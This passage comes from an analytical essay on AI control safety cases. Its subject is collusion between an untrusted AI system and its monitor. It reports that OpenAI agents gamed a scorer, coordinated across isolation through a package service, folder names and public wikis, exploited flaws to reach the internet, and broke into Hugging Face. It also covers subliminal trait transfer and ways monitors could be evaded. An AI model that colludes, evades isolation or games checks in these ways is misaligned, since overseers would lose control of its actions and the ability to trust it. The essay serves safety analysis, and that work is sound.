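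The doubts about collusion in markets give a safety case only limited support. Idowu and colleagues list conditions that make collusion easier, including a small group of actors who interact repeatedly and can observe each other. An untrusted system and its monitor are a group of two, may be closely related, and may interact thousands of times a day, so in these respects they are closer to the laboratory than to a market. A more important difference is that pricing agents are instructed to make money, which collusion helps them do, while a monitor gains nothing by passing a harmful change unless its own aims have already gone wrong. The pricing studies show that coordination doesn't need a message, but they don't estimate how likely a monitor is to take part in it.

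### Agreement without coordination

Researchers can't tell from agreement alone whether two systems coordinated or made the same mistake. To find out, they have to intervene, as Mehta and colleagues did by changing the players' instructions and Calvano and colleagues did by forcing a price cut.

Software engineers learned in the 1980s that people who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Some had hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. This works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile defence program from the same specification, without working together. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million test cases.

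Of the 27 versions, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the test cases, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently.

Programmers can produce such a result without any contact. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on half of the hard inputs and on no others, so it fails on 0.5% of all inputs. Two programs would then fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs. That is a hundred times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent.

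Language models share mistakes even more visibly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Models from different developers also share errors when they forecast events. On 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with an average of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. If three forecasters have equally large errors with variance σ² and correlation *r*, the error of their average has variance

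σ²(1 + 2*r*)/3.

With *r* at 0.77, averaging three forecasts removes only about 15% of the variance. Three independent forecasts would remove 67%.

A high rate of agreement needs a baseline, because every model may give the same wrong answer to a misleading question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to estimate one for each pair of models. The method multiplies the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is, by the chance that two wrong answers to the question match, estimated from all the other models. Agreement above this product suggests that the two models have something in common that the rest lack. Without such a baseline, we can't tell how much of the 87% agreement in the Colombian test came from the questions and how much from the models.

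### What could an argument from diversity rest on?

The software company can't block a shared background as it would block a network connection. It could argue that the untrusted system and the monitor are too different to rely on a shared background, and the simplest reason it could give is that they have different origins. Some evidence supports this argument. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Aharon and colleagues likewise found that models from one family converged substantially more often.

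But models from different companies, like the three forecasting models, can still have a lot in common. Large models learn from overlapping public text, and a model may also pick up traits from another model's output, which is called subliminal learning. The monitor's job also limits which systems can fill the role. A Q-learning program is very different from a language model, but it can't review code. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after correction for accuracy. If that trend continues, the monitors best able to catch subtle sabotage will also tend to be the most similar to the untrusted system.

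The company could measure how similarly the two systems behave, instead of inferring from their origins that they differ. This is better evidence because it would reveal similarities that the development records don't mention. But the measure is an average over the test questions, so two models with few errors in common could still agree on the type of change that matters. These studies also don't offer a way to convert an error correlation into a probability of coordination. High similarity is a reason for concern, since systems that make the same errors probably find the same options obvious. Low similarity is weaker evidence that they won't coordinate, because people with very different knowledge of law or politics can still all choose heads.

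The company could get the most direct evidence by giving copies of both systems the same choices, preventing all contact between them, and comparing the coordination index with chance. It should run the test with and without an instruction to coordinate, to distinguish similar habits from reasoning about a partner. Suppose 20 copies choose among ten options. If 12 choose the same one and the other eight each choose a different one, the index is about 0.35, compared with 0.1 by chance, and the company could no longer claim that separated copies act independently.

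A low index would be less conclusive, because small changes to the test can alter the result. In the experiment by Aharon and colleagues, different models often failed to converge where people did, particularly in Nottingham. When the researchers asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or surpassed people in both cities. Someone who ran only the original test would have underestimated what the models could do. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed what the systems see or remember, because those design choices affected whether prices stayed high in Bichler and colleagues' markets. An untrusted system that recognised the test could also avoid the obvious option on purpose.

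## Have unlisted routes turned up in real AI systems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through a service they all used to install software. In 2025, researchers found that a model can pick up a trait from another model by training on data that seems unrelated to the trait. A careful list of collusion channels would have included both the service and the training data, although the people writing it could easily have judged the training data harmless.

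### The message board at OpenAI

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and let them install software through Artifactory, a package service. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in the package service, and began leaving messages there. OpenAI later reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another.

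*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how an automated scorer worked so they could fool it. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

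OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package service, the earliest case OpenAI knows of |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking others for a missing file |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to agents using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
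| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity makes the service unavailable, and OpenAI rebuilds it with new restrictions |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a message board in the rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it stops the tests |
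| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |

Control safety cases usually address collusion between an agent and the agent monitoring it, but none of these agents was monitoring another. They still colluded, because isolation is a safeguard that relies on agents acting separately, and they defeated it together.

The incident also makes it less reassuring that a monitor gains nothing by helping the system it checks. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their tasks but joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, which may explain some of this. A developer that trains its monitor the same way can't assume the monitor will help only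 when it gains something.

### What the investigators could see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate. It also gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They could not question the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report.

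Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out, and they worried that reading about collusion might make it more likely to collude. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigation thus had the same weakness as an untrusted monitor, because the checker shared a background with the systems it checked.

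The investigators also say that their data leave out some communication. Agents used other parts of the package service, and passed files to one another through outside services and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication inside the package service. Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but did not check it carefully. They concluded from the transcripts that agents used the outside routes for only a small minority of their communication.

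This last estimate may leave out agents that used only a different board and stayed out of the attack, because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the main board, and the others by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators also traced 100 messages to their authors and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. But all 100 messages came from the main board, so the result can't show how much happened elsewhere.

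The agents' messages were also easy to find because nearly all of them began with the same two letters. With an OpenAI researcher's help, the investigators examined the other entries in the service's data, about 18.8 million of them, and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. This check might have missed messages disguised as ordinary requests, so the records are much better evidence about open message boards than about hidden codes.

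### Would a careful list have contained the package service?

The shared resource matrix, a computer security method from 1983, starts by listing every resource that both parties can read and change. The package service belongs on that list. Every agent in these tests could use it, and the permissions needed to install a package were enough to leave a message that others could read. Before July, OpenAI had also given the agents a shared login. The first boards therefore required no security flaw. Wijk and colleagues add that, as they understand it, the makers of Artifactory did not design it to keep users' activity separate.

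An analyst who filled in the matrix for two agents would have marked the service on the first pass, before looking for any indirect route. This suggests that the channel could have been foreseen and that OpenAI failed to apply a known method. OpenAI says its earlier controls addressed unauthorised outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility into what a model did on the network. These risks don't include communication between agents, so perhaps nobody had asked what the agents shared.

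By July, some people at OpenAI had seen agents use the route, so they no longer needed a method to find it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. When OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate that the board existed or why it mattered. Similarly, a safety case's list could omit a route that the company's on-call staff had already found, if the people writing it never heard about the finding.

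Agents left messages in several parts of the package service, and each part would need its own row in the matrix. In May and June, agents left messages in files. OpenAI then removed the shared login from new work and restricted what agents could ask the service to do, but two days after the rebuild, agents were writing messages in folder names. Wijk and colleagues also found messages in descriptive fields attached to stored items, and in the names of invented web pages, which the service recorded after an agent requested them. An analyst who listed the service as a single item could have checked the files, found them blocked, and wrongly concluded that the whole service was safe.

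### Too many resources to list?

A developer could object that this is much clearer in hindsight, and that the rule is sound but impossible to carry out. A large computing environment contains many shared services, each with many attributes, and an agent with web access shares every editable page with every other such agent.

Events outside OpenAI's own systems support the objection. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki, as a message board for roughly two months. Independent researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. A timeline by the blogger Simon Willison shows a human moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June, but agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, both OpenAI and the researchers say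 this activity was separate from the Hugging Face incident.

Two days after its first report, Fortune (2026) described more sites that agents had used. Agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and had exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, some of them to coordinate on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. They had also requested one page of a university's news site tens of thousands of times, and these requests left their queries in a public log. It isn't clear that any agent read this log, but one could have. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites.

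The number of sites is a weaker objection than it seems, because an engineer can list a whole class of sites at once. No engineer would have thought to list a teacher's chemistry wiki, but one could have listed "any website that records something a visitor sends", which covers the wikis, the text-sharing sites and the public log. The company could then have blocked the whole class by cutting off web access, without knowing any site's name.

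A more serious problem is that the agents in the July tests gained internet access they were not supposed to have. They did this by exploiting flaws in the package service, including some that nobody had known about. A matrix records what each agent can reach when the analyst fills it in. Once the agents reached the internet, they could use outside services and Hugging Face's datasets, which a matrix for an isolated test would have left out. The list could have been complete for the environment OpenAI thought it had and still have missed these routes.

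The environment can also store messages for agents that do not exist yet. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain privileged access. An analyst who considered only agents running at the same time would have missed this connection. The matrix can cover it only if its columns include past and future runs.

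The charge that a method was neglected best fits the route that started the incident, because OpenAI had given every agent the same writable service and staff had seen agents talking through it. For everything the agents reached afterwards, sharing fewer things among them would have helped much more than a longer list of channels.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has largely chosen to reduce what agents share. On 20 July it blocked the affected research environment's access to the package service, and it later removed the service from that environment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI has removed other potentially vulnerable shared services and now requires stronger sandboxes for untrusted code. It also reports that the company designed its network controls so that breaking into one agent's environment, or one supporting service,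 would not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

Removing a service is more convincing than restricting it, because removal also eliminates any attributes that nobody has listed. Some sharing remains, however, because the new rules bar high-risk agents from direct or indirect internet access but let them use, for specific work, a service that keeps copies of web content. If one agent's requests affect which copies another agent can see, or how quickly they arrive, that service belongs in the matrix too. OpenAI does not say whether the service keeps separate copies for separate agents.

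The company also expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This monitoring doesn't depend on a list of channels, because it can catch agents discussing a channel that nobody has listed. It suits the July agents well because they were very open in their reasoning. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But a control safety case must also allow for agents that are less open, and for a monitor that colludes with them.

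Another change is that OpenAI continuously tests the boundaries of its environments by having its own models attack them. These tests are relevant to the gap in the earlier controls only when one isolated agent tries to reach another, and what a failed attempt proves is a separate question.

*Path to Astra* (2026) describes a different test, in which OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the July evaluation in a simulated environment and offered them tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while the newer model Astra never did. Astra behaved well in those tests, but this provides no evidence about whether a route exists, because a model that does not look for a route will not find one.

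Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's remedies, which were outside the scope of their investigation. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Subliminal learning

Every route in the July incident used something agents could write to while they worked. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a less obvious route, subliminal learning, which works through training.

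*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the design. Experimenters prompt one model, the teacher, to display a trait, for instance by telling it that it is obsessed with cats. They then have it produce unrelated data, such as continuations of a number sequence that begins 845, 778, 982. The data never explicitly mention cats. When they train a second model, the student, on these data, it sometimes acquires the trait. For example, it may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

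Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open-weight model. Schrodi and colleagues later showed it in another small open-weight model, Gemma 3 4B. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model before their additional training. When the base models differed, Cloud and colleagues did not see the trait pass from teacher to student.

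The rule about shared resources covers this route. The teacher changes the training data and the student reads them, so the data need a row in the matrix. In the earlier partition, the route falls under shared background if the training took place before deployment.

But a careful analyst could have listed the data and then dismissed them. The matrix method lets an analyst conclude that the receiver learns nothing useful, and before 2025 that would have been a natural conclusion about a file of numbers with no reference to the trait. The list would still have been complete, but the analyst would have been wrong to rule out this route. The experiments showed how much a familiar medium could carry, much as history channels did for network traffic.

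The software company could easily create these conditions. It might train the monitor on thousands of changes the untrusted system had written, to teach it what normal changes look like. If both came from the same base model, the monitor might pick up a trait that no engineer could find by reading the code. The company could avoid this by training the monitor only on code written by people, or by choosing a different base model for it.

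A related question for OpenAI is whether the model behind the July attack might eventually have influenced other models, for instance by generating their training data. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this because it was outside their scope. OpenAI has promised to better filter AI-generated data that could introduce or reinforce misaligned behaviour. A filter that looks for visible signs of bad behaviour would help against ordinary imitation, but it could miss a trait that leaves no visible sign.

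These experiments do not demonstrate collusion. The experimenters gave the teacher its trait, and the teacher did not need to try to send a message. A general liking for cats is also much simpler than a policy of approving harmful changes that carry an agreed sign, and the cat experiment does not show that such a policy would transfer in the same way.

The effect may also depend on how the developer trains the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training method that leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts a small set of added parameters. If that is right, a company could close this route by training its monitor differently, and its safety case would have to record the training method as well as the source of the data. The claim is hard to check for the GPT models, in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably,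 because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

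## What do conservative capability assumptions achieve?

A developer who can't prove that an AI system lacks an ability can assume that the system has it and check whether the safety case still holds. For example, the software company doesn't know whether its untrusted system could invent a code that the monitor would understand. The company could try to prove that the system can't, with an argument from inability like Google DeepMind's. Or it could assume in its safety case that the two systems already share such a code, so it wouldn't have to prove anything about their skill. This assumption is conservative, meaning that if it is wrong, the real risk is lower than the case claims.

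Let *A* be the set of strategies that the systems can really carry out, *A*′ the set that the case assumes, and *h*(*a*) the harm that strategy *a* would do. If *A*′ includes everything in *A*, then

max *h*(*a*) over *A* ≤ max *h*(*a*) over *A*′.

Any limit on the harm from *A*′ therefore also limits the harm from *A*, so the company doesn't have to find out exactly what *A* contains. But a large *A*′ can still lack a strategy that is in *A*. If the company assumes the systems have unlimited skill at hiding messages in comments, it adds many strategies to *A*′, but none that use delays.

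### Three things to grant

"Assume the worst" can mean at least three different things in a control safety case:

| Grant | Premise the case no longer needs | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| The systems want to collude | They have no wish to do harm | The safeguards must run even if both systems are harmless |
| They can use any existing channel to its full capacity | They lack the skill to use it | The company must remove or limit channels that today's models may be unable to use |
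| The monitor contributes nothing | The monitor doesn't collude | Other safeguards must catch what the monitor would have caught |

Almost by definition, a control safety case assumes that the AI systems want to collude. Nuclear planners come close to making the same assumption about their adversaries. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) urges caution before excluding a highly capable adversary solely because it seems to lack a motive. Assuming intent doesn't affect whether a list of collusion channels is complete, because systems that want to collude still need a channel.

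Under the second grant, the company can still dismiss a channel as too weak, but only because of the channel's own limits. If the untrusted system could send one bit a night through the backup schedule, the company must count that bit in its case, even if no model has ever sent it. The company may then have to run backups at a fixed time, delay every result or strip out comments that its engineers would like to read. The grant also needs a clause for shared background, because assuming that systems use a channel's full capacity does not cover collusion that needs no message. For such collusion, the company should assume that the systems have already settled on the best joint policy.

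The third grant goes furthest, because it sets *c*, the probability in the opening formula that the monitor cooperates on a harmful change, to 1. The company no longer needs a list of channels between the untrusted system and the monitor, because it has already assumed the outcome the list was supposed to rule out. It can keep the monitor running, and the monitor may catch a lot, but the company doesn't rely on this in its safety case. The IAEA has a similar rule that planners should not exclude an adversary just because existing security measures would stop it, since an operator might later remove those measures. The guide calls this "a deliberately conservative assumption".

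A monitor can do worse than contribute nothing, though. Its low scores could lead engineers to skip reviewing harmful changes, or it could tell the untrusted system which changes someone else will check. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay, which creates new hazards because it can fail too. The company therefore has to show that its other checks work as well alongside a hostile monitor as they would with no monitor. It could start by hiding the monitor's scores from the people who do the second check.

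### What the discount costs

Suppose the monitor misses 5% of harmful actions and a second check misses 20%. An action gets through only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, the share that gets through is

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%.

If the company discounts the monitor, the share is 20% instead of 1%. The second check must then miss no more than 1% by itself to bring the share back to 1%.

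The company could also take a middle position and trust the monitor's 5% miss rate but not the independence of the two checks. In the worst case, the second check misses everything that the monitor misses, and 5% gets through.

| Assumption about the monitor | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|
| It misses 5%, independently of the second check | 1% |
| It misses 5%, possibly the same actions as the second check | At most 5% |
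| It contributes nothing | 20% |

Bloomfield and Rushby support giving up the assumption of independence. They have little doubt that diverse components make a system more reliable, but they find it very difficult to quantify by how much. Still, the middle position protects the company only against shared mistakes, because a miss rate from tests doesn't account for collusion. A company with partial confidence in its monitor could claim a figure between 5% and 20%, but it would have to justify that confidence.

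Lowering the second check's miss rate from 20% to 1% takes much more labor. Suppose the check is an engineer who reads each change. Two engineers whose misses are independent would together miss 4%, and three would miss 0.8%, so each change needs three readers. At 5,000 changes a day, that makes 15,000 readings, and the company brought in a monitor because nobody had time for 5,000. The calculation also assumes independence again, this time between colleagues. The company could instead restrict the untrusted system to software that can't do much damage, but it would then give up much of the work it wanted the system to do.

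### An attacker who controls the whole network

Cryptographers have made generous assumptions about attackers' abilities for decades. In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) studied how two people can exchange a secret over a network when a "saboteur" can read, stop or replace any message. The saboteur is also a legitimate user, so he can start conversations and receive messages from anyone.

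In public-key encryption, anybody can encrypt a message for Bob, but only Bob can decrypt it. In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, Alice sends Bob an encrypted secret with her name on the outside. Bob decrypts it, encrypts it again for the person named on the outside, and sends it back as a receipt. A saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and forwards it. Bob then encrypts the secret for the saboteur, who can read it without breaking any cipher. Alice and Bob can prevent this by encrypting the sender's name together with the secret, but if they then add another layer of encryption, the saboteur can get the secret again.

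Dolev and Yao proved that a protocol in which people only encrypt and decrypt is secure if and only if it meets two simple conditions. Every message must have some encryption with one of the two users' keys, and anyone who applies their own decryption when writing a reply must also apply their own encryption. Bob's receipt fails the second condition. The theorem covers every sequence of interceptions and replacements, however long, so like a proof of noninterference, it doesn't depend on a list.

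The result also depends on assumptions that favour the defender. In Dolev and Yao's model, the attacker is as strong as possible on the network, but no one can break the ciphers or tamper with the public directory of keys. Dolev and Yao call their definition of security conservative because it counts attacks that work only if Alice starts another conversation, which she may never do. That description is accurate but covers only one aspect of the model, and they acknowledge that other kinds of sabotage exist.

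A 2017 attack on Wi-Fi, known as KRACK, exposed a gap of this kind. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. Researchers had proved this handshake secure in 2005, and nobody had found a weakness in it in 14 years. Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, explains how he and Frank Piessens broke it:

1. The phone receives the third message, sends the fourth and installs the key.
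2. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time, which resets a counter that must never repeat a value under one key.
4. Because the values now repeat, the attacker can decrypt traffic and, with some ciphers, forge it.

Vanhoef reports that every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some variant of the attack. Windows and iOS were not vulnerable to the attack on this handshake because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated third message.

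KRACK did not refute the 2005 proof. According to Vanhoef, the proof established that the key stays secret and that both sides are who they claim to be, and both remain true under the attack. But the proof did not model when a device installs the key. Assuming a stronger attacker would not have fixed this, since KRACK requires only the power to block and replay messages, which Dolev and Yao had already granted attackers in 1983. Researchers later built a model that included repeated counter values, found the attack in it, and proved that certain patches prevent it.

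The second assumption has the same limit, because "any existing channel" covers only the channels in the company's model of its system. If the model leaves out delays, the company's case will count zero bits passing through them, however capable it assumes the two AI systems to be.

### Design basis threats

Nuclear regulators write their assumptions about attackers into a document called a design basis threat. The IAEA defines it as the characteristics of potential attackers, both insiders and outsiders, against which a facility designs and evaluates its physical protection. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says its rules have included design basis threats since 1979.

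The current American rule, given in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, assumes attackers who have military training and automatic weapons, are willing to kill or be killed, can enter at several points at once and may have an insider who disables the alarms. It also includes bombs in land vehicles and boats, and a cyber attack. It does not list an attack from the air, an omission also noted in World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. The regulator dealt with aircraft in separate rules, but a reader who saw how strict this rule is about ground attacks could easily assume it was as strict about every other kind.

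Bloomfield and Rushby describe the general method as choosing justified worst cases that bound all the others, such as the largest credible tsunami. They warn that events can vary along many dimensions and that for AI it may be difficult to list enough of them. Tsunamis can be ranked by height, but collusion channels have no such common scale, so the worst channel of one type doesn't bound a channel of another.

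Capability assumptions also become outdated. In about 2010, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of American reactor security, described in NEI Magazine the history of the threat that US reactors had to be protected against. In the 1990s it consisted of three attackers and one insider who only supplied information. It had hardly changed since the 1970s, when people expected intelligence agencies to detect any larger conspiracy and did not believe that terrorists were willing to die. On 11 September 2001, nearly 20 attackers in four teams carried out a plot that they had prepared for months inside the country without detection. In 2003 the regulator ordered plants to prepare for a larger threat, but the new rule did not become final until 2007.

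The old assumption of a three-person attack team was still useful because inspectors could test plants against it. Nearly half of the plants failed to stop the team in mock attacks, even though their managers had known about the exercises months in advance. Stating a more severe assumption would not have made those plants safer.

An AI developer's assumptions may expire much faster. Suppose the company assumes that its untrusted system can hide ten times as many bits in a comment as it has managed in tests. If this ability doubles every six months, the margin lasts 6 × log₂ 10, or about 20 months. The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, with extra reviews when the threat changes. A company that replaces its models more often than that would do better to review its assumptions with each new model. Assuming that the system can use a channel's full capacity leaves no margin to use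 up, which is a good reason to prefer that assumption to "ten times what we saw". But it covers only existing channels, and a more capable model may open new ones, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they exploited unknown flaws in the package service.

Concern about cost can lead planners to assume less capable adversaries. The IAEA tells planners not to simply combine the most extreme traits of different adversaries, and it accepts that weighing costs against benefits may lower the assumed capabilities. Lyman reports that American officials removed some weapons from a draft threat after the industry objected. Government auditors urged the regulator to avoid appearing to base the threat on what plants could afford to defend against. The argument continues in reactor licensing, where the regulator's chairman said in July 2026 that a proposed overhaul would remove "unnecessary conservatism",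 according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

I think extreme assumptions about an adversary's capabilities are easier to defend for AI than for nuclear plants. Nuclear planners can use intelligence about real groups to judge which combinations of traits are credible, whereas an AI developer has little basis for saying what its next model will be able and willing to do. The state also takes primary responsibility for adversaries stronger than those a nuclear plant must plan for. An AI developer that assumes a weaker adversary to save money should say who will deal with a stronger one.

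### Does discounting the monitor avoid the list?

A developer could argue that the third grant makes it unnecessary to show that the list of channels is complete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' safety policies, recommends spelling out the assumptions behind automated monitoring and suggests the absence of collusion between the monitor and the model as one of them. A case that gives the monitor no credit for catching anything does not need this assumption. An unlisted channel between the monitor and the model then can't weaken the claim that the second check misses only 1%, as long as the monitor can't interfere with that check.

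The second check raises the question of completeness again. A miss rate of 1% has to hold for every way a harmful change could get past the check, including ways that nobody tried when measuring the rate. The untrusted system might mislead the engineer with a plausible comment, learn which changes get only a quick look, or find a way to install a change without submitting it. The company needs a list of such routes or a proof that covers them all, and it can overlook a route just as it can overlook a collusion channel. If the second check is another AI system, the company again needs a list of collusion channels. It could discount this check too, but it would then have to assume that every harmful action gets through, and the case would have to rest on something else.

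Bloomfield and Rushby recommend planning for threats beyond the design basis as well, both those that people dismissed as incredible and those that nobody knew about. If the company can undo any change within an hour, it can limit the damage from many attacks, whichever route they took, but undoing a change would not help if it had already sent out secret data.

The discount is most useful when the remaining safeguard is much simpler than the monitor. A short program that rejects any change to the encryption code shares no background with the untrusted system and can't decide to cooperate with it. The company must still consider how a harmful change could get past the program, for instance by editing a different file in a way that weakens the encryption. But engineers can examine a short program and everything it reads far more thoroughly than they can examine two language models.

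## How much risk should be assigned to unlisted routes?

Suppose the software company has analysed ten collusion channels and puts the chance of serious harm through each at no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. It adds the ten figures and reports a total of at most 1 in 10,000. The sum is right for the ten channels, but the company wants to make a claim about the whole deployment, and for that it needs one more term:

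*R* ≤ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ + *u*.

Here *R* is the total risk, *r*ᵢ is the risk through channel *i*, and *u* is the risk through unlisted routes. A company that leaves *u* out of the sum has set it to zero, which few engineers would do explicitly in a safety case. Dividing the channels into classes that cover everything doesn't help, because *u* is then in the catch-all class and in the unexamined parts of the other classes.

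Nobody can measure *u* directly, but people can at least argue about the two quantities that multiply to give it: the chance that the list is incomplete and the chance of harm if it is.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split risk this way for catastrophes such as pandemics and asteroid impacts. Let *X* be the catastrophe and let *A* mean that the argument in a risk report is sound. Then

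P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, because its authors can't fully allow for the possibility that the argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts that probability at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The reader's probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

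The same split works for the ten channels. If the company thinks there is a 5% chance that its list is incomplete, and that an incomplete list would have a 1% chance a year of leading to serious harm, then *u* is 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000 a year. That is five times the total for all ten listed channels.

The 5% is invented, and real figures for such doubts are hard to find. Ord and colleagues reported that about 0.006% of medical papers are retracted, but a statistical model put the rate between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that range is a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

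One of their historical cases closely resembles the problem of an incomplete list. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers could have taken the most pessimistic value for every reaction in their model and still missed the lithium-7 reactions. Ord and colleagues therefore hold that conservative estimates are not enough when the theory, model or calculation may be wrong.

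A flaw in an argument doesn't always mean danger, though. In 1999 physicists calculated that a particle accelerator at Brookhaven had less than 2 chances in a billion per year of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter. The calculation had about 30 steps, so even one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. In 2005, after the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The physicists had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. The corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion, which was lower than the original. So P(*X* | not *A*) can be small, and a company that thinks it is small for its own list should say why.

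Extra uncertainty can generally lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues point out that when the claimed probability is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They agree that some doubt will always remain, but note that a second, independent argument reduces it. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%. The company might pair its list with a limit on the total information that can reach the monitor. But if it derives both from the same diagram of the system, a connection missing from the diagram could defeat both.

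### A worst case from two numbers

The company may feel unable to estimate how likely harm would be if its list were incomplete. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) derives a bound that doesn't require that estimate.

Their question came out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The plant's main protection system ran on software and was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. At one stage, some of the reasoning seemed to be that people who were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues examined whether that is ever legitimate.

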